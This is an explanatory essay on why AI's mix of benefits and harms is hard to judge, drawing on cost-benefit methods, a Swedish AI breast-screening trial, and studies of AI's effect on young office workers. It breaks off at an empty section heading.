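# How AI's mix of benefits and harms complicates public judgement of it

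## What it means to weigh AI's benefits against its harms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as reading a medical scan or writing a letter. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals, banks, armies and schoolchildren use these systems, with results that range from cancers found early to jobs lost. Judging whether AI is good or bad overall therefore means weighing effects that differ in kind and certainty and fall on different people.

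AI's effects also differ in how easy they are to see. A cancer that doctors find at screening with AI's help is a concrete benefit, one that someone can count and trace to the technology. Job loss is usually closer to a diffuse harm, one spread over many people or years, or mixed with other causes, so that no single case can be clearly traced to AI. But harms can also be concrete and benefits diffuse. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe an 85-year-old American patient whose insurance payments stopped because an AI system had predicted that she would be ready to leave care in 17 days. When that day came, she was in severe pain and could not push a walker. A slight rise in productivity across a whole economy, by contrast, is a benefit that few individuals would notice.

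### Dual use

A technology with good and bad effects is usually called "dual use", a phrase with two meanings. The older, narrower meaning comes from arms control. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) gives the best-known AI example, a demonstration that drug-discovery software could propose highly toxic compounds, though nobody made any of them.

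Later writers broadened the meaning of "dual use". Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, trace its shift from "civilian or military" towards "good or bad", and *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes the same shift in writing about AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that both meanings are still used. The broader meaning, that one technology can produce both benefits and harms, is the one that matters for judging AI as a whole, because harms such as biased loan decisions have nothing to do with the military.

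Even some broad definitions are too narrow for this purpose. Righetti and Boulanin adopt one in which a technology has a good intended use and a harmful secondary use that its developers never intended. This fits a terrorist using a hobby drone, but it fits job loss badly, because an employer who installs software to employ fewer clerks is using it exactly as the seller intended.

Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens argue that the label "dual use" describes a technology's possible applications but cannot establish whether they are right or wrong. One of their examples is a quantum brain scanner that checks soldiers for damage from explosions. Although this use is military, few people would want to withhold it.

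### What an overall verdict requires

Governments weigh mixed effects routinely, and their manuals show how much goes into a verdict. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), which British officials must follow when they propose significant public spending, starts from a list of effects on the whole of society, well beyond the office that wants the money. Each effect then needs a probability and a value. The standard way to combine them is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, sets out as a sum of values weighted by their probabilities:

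*V* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

*V* is the net value, *p*₁ the probability of the first effect and *v*₁ its value, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm, and so on down the list. (Adding up separate effects this way assumes that the worth of one does not depend on whether another happens.)

Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that has a 90% chance of saving it £1 million and a 10% chance of causing £5 million of damage. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5, a gain of £0.4 million. If the chance of damage is 20%, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, a loss of £0.2 million. Two people who agree about what matters can therefore reach opposite verdicts because one thinks the damage is twice as likely. The UK government asks officials to look for the point at which the verdict changes, called the switching value, which in this example is a one-in-six chance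 of damage.

The values also need a baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. The British guidance calls this "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean nothing would happen. Doctors found cancers before AI and would go on finding them without it, and firms cut staff before AI too. Only the difference from the baseline counts, so making the baseline too bleak makes AI look better than it is.

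The guidance also sets a time horizon, which is ten years for most proposals and sixty for roads, railways and new buildings. It discounts effects too, counting them for less the further off they are. The usual rate is 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, but effects on health and life have a lower rate of 1.5%. The difference matters for AI because its benefits include better health and its harms include lost earnings. A ten-year horizon would leave out an effect worth £1,000 that arrives in twenty years. Under a longer horizon, that effect would count for about £742 if it is a health gain and about £503 if it is a wage.

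Finally, weighing benefits against harms requires deciding how to compare one group's gains with another's losses. Adding the pounds together treats a pound as worth the same to everyone. The UK government's alternative is to weight each group's pounds by dividing the national median household income by the group's median income, both adjusted for household size, and raising the result to the power 1.3. Each pound then counts about 2.5 times for a group on half the national median and about 0.4 times for a group on twice the median. If an automated service earns the richer group £2,000 and costs the poorer group £1,000, society is £1,000 better off without the weights but about £1,650 worse off with them. Officials who apply the weights must show both figures, and learning more about the service would not settle which one to use.

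### What the sum leaves out

Even complete figures on AI's benefits and harms would leave out some of what people object to, most clearly violations of rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson takes up a question that the philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974: if a harm would violate someone's rights, how small a probability of that harm also violates them? If any probability did, nobody could drive through a town, since every driver slightly raises the residents' risk of death. The right not to be put at risk therefore has to give way sometimes, and Hansson finds no credible rule for when. The same problem arises with AI in the many courts that use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A person whom a judge detains because of such a prediction can feel wronged however many crimes the software prevents among other people.

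Weighing options by expected harm can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one option exposes one person to a 90% chance of death, and another exposes a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 for the first and 1 for the second, so the first has the lower expected harm. Many people would still choose the second because it does not single anyone out.

The formula also needs a common unit, and analysts normally choose money. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed deriving the value of a life from the risks people accept. If someone will take a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $400, the implied value is $4 million. Critics reply that lives and money have no common measure and that putting a price on human life disrespects it. Defenders answer that the figure is only a technical device to help a government with a fixed budget save as many lives as it can. This is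 a good defence when comparing two road-safety schemes, but it is much weaker for effects such as social isolation or cultural impoverishment, which Hansson lists among those that this kind of analysis tends to omit because they are hard to quantify.

The UK government has officials describe these in words beside the numbers, and tells them that no single summary figure is enough for a judgement. A person answering an opinion poll still has to give a single overall answer in a few seconds.

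### Effects that come apart, and effects that do not

Much of the difficulty goes away when the effects are separable, meaning that someone can restrict a harmful use and keep the good one. Righetti and Boulanin list ways to do this in robotics: releasing work in stages, giving access only to researchers the developer has vetted, publishing a version with fewer functions, or writing prohibitions into the licence, as the robot maker Boston Dynamics does when it forbids customers to arm its general-purpose machines. Export controls similarly restrict certain sales while allowing ordinary trade to continue.

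Restrictions seldom separate benefits from harms perfectly. Vetting will shut out some honest researchers, and Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens doubt that anyone could keep soldiers' personal smartphones out of their working lives. A restriction therefore has to be judged by how much of the benefit it preserves.

Effects are inseparable when the same change produces both the good and the bad. For example, the UK government lists efficiency savings that reduce labour costs as a benefit that frees up public money, but a clerk who loses a job to those savings would count the same change as a harm. The official definitions allow for both, since a benefit is anything that at least one party sees as an advantage, and a cost is anything that at least one party sees as a disadvantage. No licence condition can preserve this saving while preventing the job loss. A government can compensate the clerk, but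 that moves the loss to taxpayers.

An overall verdict makes sense when benefits and harms are inseparable. People then have to accept or reject them together, and adding them up, however incompletely, helps them judge which is better. When the effects can be separated, nobody has to make that choice. Someone may welcome robots in operating theatres and want armed robots off the streets, and the obvious policy is to allow the first and ban the second. If a pollster asks that person whether robots are good or bad overall, the answer will hide the person's actual view.

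### One word for many technologies

The word "AI" makes this weighing even harder because it covers very different technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor open their book with an imaginary world whose only word for transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side is thinking of bicycles and the other of trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ask their car dealers about faster models. Narayanan and Kapoor think we are in roughly this situation with AI. ChatGPT has little in common with the software a bank uses to assess loan applicants, they write, in how it works, who uses it or how it fails. They are cautiously optimistic about generative AI, which produces text and images, but say that predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to individual people, often does not work at all.

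The comparison with vehicles is limited because today's AI systems share a foundation in machine learning, as Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) note in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, whereas a bicycle and a truck have no engine in common. A decision to speed up or slow down work on that foundation would affect many good and bad uses at once, and at that level their effects become hard to separate. It is therefore meaningful to ask about AI in general, and researchers often do. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 99 dealt with AI in general. But the answers are hard to interpret because AI is a "varied and shifting concept", as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) put it in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*. Two respondents, or the same respondent two years apart, may be judging different things.

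### What people say about risk and benefit

The perceived risk and perceived benefit of AI are how risky and how useful people say it is, and either can be far from the measured effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "risk perception" is a misleading name, because nobody perceives a risk the way they perceive a colour. People's answers express attitudes and expectations, and depend on things that a probability leaves out, such as whether people feel in control. They may also depend on affect, a quick feeling that something is good or bad. Psychologists have proposed that people judge both risk and benefit by that one feeling, a shortcut they call the affect heuristic.

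People can be ambivalent about AI, holding favourable and unfavourable views of it at once, rather than finding it either useful and safe or useless and dangerous. Ambivalence differs from indifference, which is having neither kind of view. *Conditional Values* (2026) cites work by the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway showing that positive and negative attitudes to AI can coexist in one person, so a high score on one does not imply a low score on the other. Dreksler and colleagues likewise find that many survey respondents express mixed views.

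Common survey questions can miss when someone has both strong hopes and strong fears about AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, asked people whether the benefits of further AI development outweigh the risks, on a scale from 1 (risks definitely outweigh benefits) to 7 (benefits definitely outweigh risks). This is a balance question, which asks for a single overall verdict. Someone whose hopes and fears are equally strong will probably choose 4, as will someone who has never thought about AI.

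The same survey had people rate AI's likely impact on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The answers were so closely correlated that the researchers combined them into one scale (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.92). This means that people who were more hopeful than others about one area tended to be more hopeful about the rest. It doesn't establish that they judged AI in an all-or-nothing way, because alpha would be just as high if every respondent had rated healthcare two points above jobs.

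This leaves two questions open. The first is what makes AI's benefits and harms hard to weigh in a given case. The probabilities may be unknown, the baseline may be disputed, the losses may fall on people who share none of the gains, or the choice may involve values that nobody can put a price on. The second is whether people weigh benefits against harms at all, or decide that AI is wholly good or wholly dangerous and then judge the details to match. Evidence from medicine, employment, gene technology and opinion research bears on both questions.

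## AI in breast-cancer screening: a benefit measured in a trial

Researchers have measured what AI adds to breast-cancer screening, so they don't have to guess what would have happened without it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish team randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found more cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. The smaller workload is good for clinics short of doctors, but perhaps not for the doctors who read the scans.

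### How the trial worked

In screening, women without symptoms have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting scans, read each one. The first report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), notes that double reading takes a lot of work when many countries are short of breast radiologists, and that it still misses some cancers. Cancers found between screenings, called interval cancers, tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. When researchers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find highly suspicious signs in 20–30% of these cases.

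The trial, MASAI, took place within Sweden's ordinary screening programme at four sites in the southwest. Women took part unless they opted out, and only 172 of 106,106 did. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. Neither she nor the person taking the images knew which. The radiologists did know, so they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

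In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms with scores of 8 and above, and the radiologists looked at these marks only after reading the image. They were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

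The radiologists made the final decision and often overruled the software. They called back only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk category, according to the trial's second report (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The trial therefore tested one arrangement of doctors working with AI, and it cannot show how well the software would do alone.

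### What the researchers counted

The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Together with the 2025 report, they give these counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (within two years) | 82 | 93 |
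| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The difference is about 1.4 per 1,000, or one extra cancer detected for roughly every 700 women screened. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 0.5 and 2.3 per 1,000. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected and only seven more false alarms.

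The gain was less clear at first. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). They concluded only that the method was safe. By the end of the trial, the increase had grown from 20% to 29% and was significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got better at using the software, though chance could also explain some of the growth.

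The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced them. The trial was designed to test a more modest claim, that AI-supported screening would not lead to over 20% more interval cancers than double reading, and the result narrowly met that standard. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press text published by ecancer, presents the 12% as an established reduction and doesn't mention that the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did have fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues offer that comparison only as a description.

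This is nevertheless a concrete benefit, for three reasons. The control group provides the baseline that people usually have to assume when they argue about AI. The outcome is a count of cancers that laboratories confirmed from tissue samples. And because a computer assigned the women at random, the only systematic difference between the groups was how radiologists read the scans, so that difference caused the extra detections.

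### What the trial cannot yet show

Finding a cancer is useful only if the patient benefits. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and detecting one is called overdiagnosis. It exposes women to unnecessary surgery, radiation or chemotherapy, as the Danish researcher Karsten Jørgensen and colleagues stress in work covered by AuntMinnie's *Cochrane group again takes aim at breast screening*.

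Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the trial recorded 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of disease, so the control group probably had undetected cancers to match most of the 65 extra ones in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers would have been detected later without AI, and finding them earlier may have helped those women. Others might never have been detected. If both groups have the same screening from now on, the control group should gradually catch up on the first kind but not on the second.

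Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, cannot show whether the extra cancers AI found were dangerous or overdiagnosed, because both raise it. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%, most of the reported increase to 80.5%.

The types of cancer give some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and 23 were "in situ", meaning they had not. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had 16 cancers of the aggressive "triple-negative" type, against 6 in the control group. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, with 100 in the AI group against 67 in the control group, and low-grade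 tumours generally grow more slowly.

Estimates of overdiagnosis from ordinary screening are of limited help in judging AI, because they average over all the cancers that screening finds. AuntMinnie's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* covers a British study of more than 57,000 women, which estimated that 3.7% of the cancers found at screening were overdiagnosed, and notes that other studies vary widely. The rate could be quite different among the extra cancers found with AI, which two radiologists would have missed.

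No one knows yet how many deaths AI-supported screening prevents, if any. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of deaths from breast cancer. If she is right, the uncertainty about interval cancers applies to deaths too. In an earlier interview, Healio's *Q&A* (2025), Lång said it was important to see whether the next round of screening would find fewer advanced cancers.

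It is also unclear how far the result applies elsewhere. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Hernström and colleagues cite two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4–5%. They suggest that the software and how radiologists used it may explain the gap. In November 2026, England launched a larger trial, a £10 million study due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

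### Fewer readings: a benefit or a threat?

The 44% cut in radiologists' workload is the trial's most certain result and the hardest to classify as good or bad. Radiologists did about 1,150 readings per 1,000 women with AI and 2,070 without it. The number of readings needed to screen 1,000 women without AI would cover about 1,800 with it.

This is plainly a benefit for the many clinics that cannot find enough radiologists. Lund University's statement on the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, says that breast radiologists are in short supply and that many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that shortages make double reading hard to sustain in several countries. Demand may also grow, because guidelines now recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies as well.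 This is expected to increase the workload, according to a German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the United States, the physician Robin Blackstone (2026) writes in *AI Reads First* that there are too few radiologists, scans have become more complex and patients are waiting longer for results.

Demand for radiologists appears to have stayed strong as AI has spread. But a shortage is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because it doesn't show how many radiologists clinics would be looking for without the software. A hospital with four vacancies might fill two and buy software to cover the rest. Nobody would lose a job, and nobody could say that AI had kept them from getting one, but there would be two fewer posts. This harm would be diffuse, even though it comes from the same software as the concrete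 benefit.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on staffing. Suppose a programme that screens women aged 50 to 69 extends its range to 45 to 74. If each age band is the same size, it will have 50% more mammograms to read. With the Swedish method, the total number of readings would still be about a sixth lower than before. A clinic that had been a sixth short of readers would now have enough, while one with no vacancies would need fewer. (This assumes that every reading takes the same time. The trial counted readings, not hours, and radiologists also do much besides screening.)

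Jessie Gommers, first author of the final report, said in the press text that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. Gommers expects the time saved to go to other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. This is a good answer to the fear that the profession will disappear, but it is less reassuring about the number of jobs, since having one reader for most scans instead of two requires fewer people.

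Keeping one human reader as a safeguard also depends on having started with two. American clinics normally use a single radiologist, as the cardiologist Eric Topol points out, so it is doubtful that the Swedish saving would carry over. Topol expects that they could still save a lot of work by delegating the scans with very low risk scores to AI. But then no radiologist would look at those scans.

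Some radiologists would prefer AI to do their paperwork and leave the reading of images to people. Blackstone describes two of them, William Boonn and Woojin Kim in Philadelphia, who have founded a company to help overstretched radiologists. Blackstone objects that "paperwork never missed a cancer". The Swedish trial supports Blackstone's view that AI can improve the reading, but it is poor evidence for removing radiologists from that work, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

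AI may improve detection even when it doesn't reduce radiologists' work. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists still read each scan, now with AI support. On mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, while the share of women called back rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared these women with past patients rather than a randomised control group, so its results are less reliable than the Swedish ones. If the results are right, health services can choose whether to use AI only to improve detection or also to reduce radiologists' work. Forgoing that reduction is hard for a clinic that cannot find a second radiologist.

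### Does a benefit with a face count for more?

A woman whose cancer doctors caught early is easier to picture than a job that a hospital never advertised, so one might expect her story to outweigh the lost job in people's judgement, whatever the numbers. The best-known evidence comes from research on charity, which finds that people give more to help one particular person than to help many people they know only as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect.

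Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the effect with real money. They approached 121 people sitting alone in an American student centre and paid each $5 to complete an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters gave statistics about hunger in Africa, such as that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. Others had a picture and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

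Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Among them, the gap narrowed only because donations for Rokia fell, to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. In another of the experiments, with 159 people, Rokia's story raised $2.38 alone but $1.43 when the statistics accompanied it.

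The samples were small, with only about 30 people in each group of the first experiment. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. In the original experiment, whether the victim was identifiable accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations. Maier and colleagues estimated zero, with an upper limit of 0.3%. Such a narrow margin requires a large sample, so this is much stronger evidence than a small study that found no effect.

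The failure does not disprove every version of the claim. *Compassion Fade* (2014) cites numerous earlier studies in which people gave more help to a single person with a name and a face than to a group. But more recent experiments suggest that identifying a victim affects feelings more than actions. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), identifying a child made people more emotional but not more willing to donate. Small and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. Their participants gave more to Rokia but did not report significantly stronger feelings about her situation, which fits poorly with the theory that sympathy drives the giving. It is plausible that faces affect how people feel, but there is little reason to assume that they change what people decide.

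Applying even that much to AI takes a further step, because the people who benefited from the Swedish trial can't be identified either. The researchers know that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but not which of the 338 women diagnosed in that group would otherwise have gone undiagnosed. Hernström and colleagues print the scan of one woman whose 5-millimetre tumour the software circled. Since the radiologists read each image before they saw the marks, they may well have spotted the tumour anyway.

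A hospital could still put that woman on a poster, and a trade union could do the same with a radiologist who had lost a job. One person can illustrate AI's harms too, such as the 85-year-old patient whose insurer stopped paying for her care. The charity experiments cannot predict which poster would persuade more people, because they compared two ways of asking for help with hunger and did not compare one person's gain with another's loss.

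## Job loss: a harm that is hard to measure and attribute

Economists can't randomly assign half of an economy to use AI, as the Swedish researchers did with women who came for screening. To learn whether AI causes job losses, they have to compare workers, firms or occupations that already differed in other ways. By late 2026 they had found little sign that AI had reduced total employment in the United States, but fairly strong signs that people in their early twenties were having trouble finding certain kinds of office work. How much of that trouble AI caused is still in dispute.

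### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Firms and workers choose whether to use AI, so those that use it differ from those that don't. Danish workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had no encouragement and did not use them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that the whole difference predated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so it can't be credited to the chatbots. Job losses can also be wrongly attributed to AI, because a firm in trouble may buy it to save money and then cut staff it would have cut anyway.

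Without a control group, researchers often use past trends as the baseline. In November 2026, two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual fall since April 2023 at about 700,000. The larger figure includes expected jobs that were never created, so a different trend line would change it. The two groups caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

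Some researchers think most of the job loss linked to AI consists of people who were never hired, which makes it hard to trace. Unemployment benefit claims miss many of these cases because people normally need to have lost a job to qualify. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the broader point that changes in official unemployment figures are hard to attribute to AI because it is spreading through many kinds of workplace.

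AI can also change a job without ending it. Of the Danish chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, and the share was about 17% where employers promoted chatbots. In the United States, *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that workers whose jobs were highly exposed to AI had become more likely than others to change activities within their jobs. Someone who used to write reports and now corrects a chatbot's drafts may like the work much more or much less, but payroll records don't capture that change.

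Timing also makes it hard to attribute job losses to AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argue in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate rises may explain much of what others blame on AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their argument that the occupations most exposed to AI cluster in industries that are sensitive to interest rates, such as finance and information, and that advertisements for jobs in those occupations began to decline before ChatGPT existed.

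A firm's announcement that it is replacing people with AI is weak evidence that AI caused the job losses. A chief executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat, arguing that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting (quoted in Fairlie and Wu, 2026, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*). Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a reason to play down the harm. Firms may also keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff or customers. A count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI could therefore be too high or too low.

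### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already eliminating jobs comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and its data now run to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could do or speed up their tasks. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations.

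Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, they would have had about 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start. They had about 89, a shortfall of 21, or 19%. About half of this shortfall is an actual decline, and the other half is missed growth. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

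Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to a slump in their industries. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave both exposed jobs and other jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to the model, but showed no such pattern where users mostly worked with its help. One possible explanation is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is much of what new graduates offer, more easily than knowledge from experience.

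*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, found a similar pattern in government records. It divided the economy into groups by industry and state. In the fifth of groups with the most exposure to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main cause was again a drop in hiring. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this was because it is calculated relative to the number of young employees, which had fallen.

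Interest rates seem to explain only part of this. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how sensitive each occupation is to them, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrows only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Their measure of sensitivity may miss how the 2022 rises affected offices, because it comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected the production of goods. Using another method, Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment.

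The pandemic also makes job losses harder to attribute to AI. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed in 2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the 2020 gain, but the other 17 left young workers in exposed occupations well below their position before the pandemic, so a return to normal cannot be the whole explanation.

The most serious doubt concerns education. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. In a second sample of firms, the gap falls from 19 points to 6, which is small enough to be due to chance. But this adjustment could also remove some of AI's effect, because if AI replaces book learning, graduates are the people it would hurt.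 Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted and unadjusted figures as the ends of a range and say that they have not shown AI to be the cause.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard knew which workers used AI, which the ADP records don't show. With Denmark's statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared how these changed for users and non-users in the two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no difference, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

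Employment was weakening for young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, as it was for young Americans. But their employment did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at workplaces that didn't. This is the best evidence against blaming AI, because if AI were the cause, one would expect the firms using it to need fewer recruits.

The Danish comparison could still miss an effect. If firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later, those that have not yet adopted it will cut back too, and the two groups will look alike. The records also end in December 2024, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, cites American research that found slower junior hiring inside firms that had adopted AI.

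More recent American figures are also fairly reassuring. Fairlie and Wu used a monthly government survey to examine the summer of 2026, when they thought AI might be common enough at work to affect new graduates. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump from previous summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The same was true when they also counted as unemployed people who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which adds nearly two percentage points to the rate.

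Across the workforce, researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). A Yale analysis in October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

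In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in benefit claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. But claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, and they rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. These claims come from people who had jobs and lost them, so the change may not be limited to hiring.

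### Why the studies disagree

Some of these findings are compatible because they concern groups of very different sizes. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the people in the ADP records, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. These exposed young workers are therefore less than 6% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by about 1% at most, which is easy to miss in national figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves report no widespread job losses.

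The studies also measure different things. The payroll study counts workers by occupation, so a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café shows up as one fewer programmer. Fairlie and Wu's study counts the same graduate as employed. Both studies can be right, and the graduate may still have lost a good deal of income.

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI in different ways. The California researchers use two measures, one of what AI could do in each occupation and one of what people use it for. In September 2026, the first gave an average of about 49,900 new claims a month from highly exposed occupations, and the second about 65,300. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the payroll findings hold up fairly well under different measures, so the choice of measure probably explains only a little of the disagreement over payrolls.

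Payroll records and national surveys disagree about young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. Between 2022 and 2024, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in ADP's payroll records, but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap is over 20 points in both. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the disagreement. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, which has few very small firms.

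There is good reason to think that young people in the United States are finding it harder to get office jobs that are exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of this difficulty, though the Danish results are evidence against this and the size of AI's contribution is unknown. The evidence that AI has already reduced the total number of jobs is much weaker.

### What the public expects

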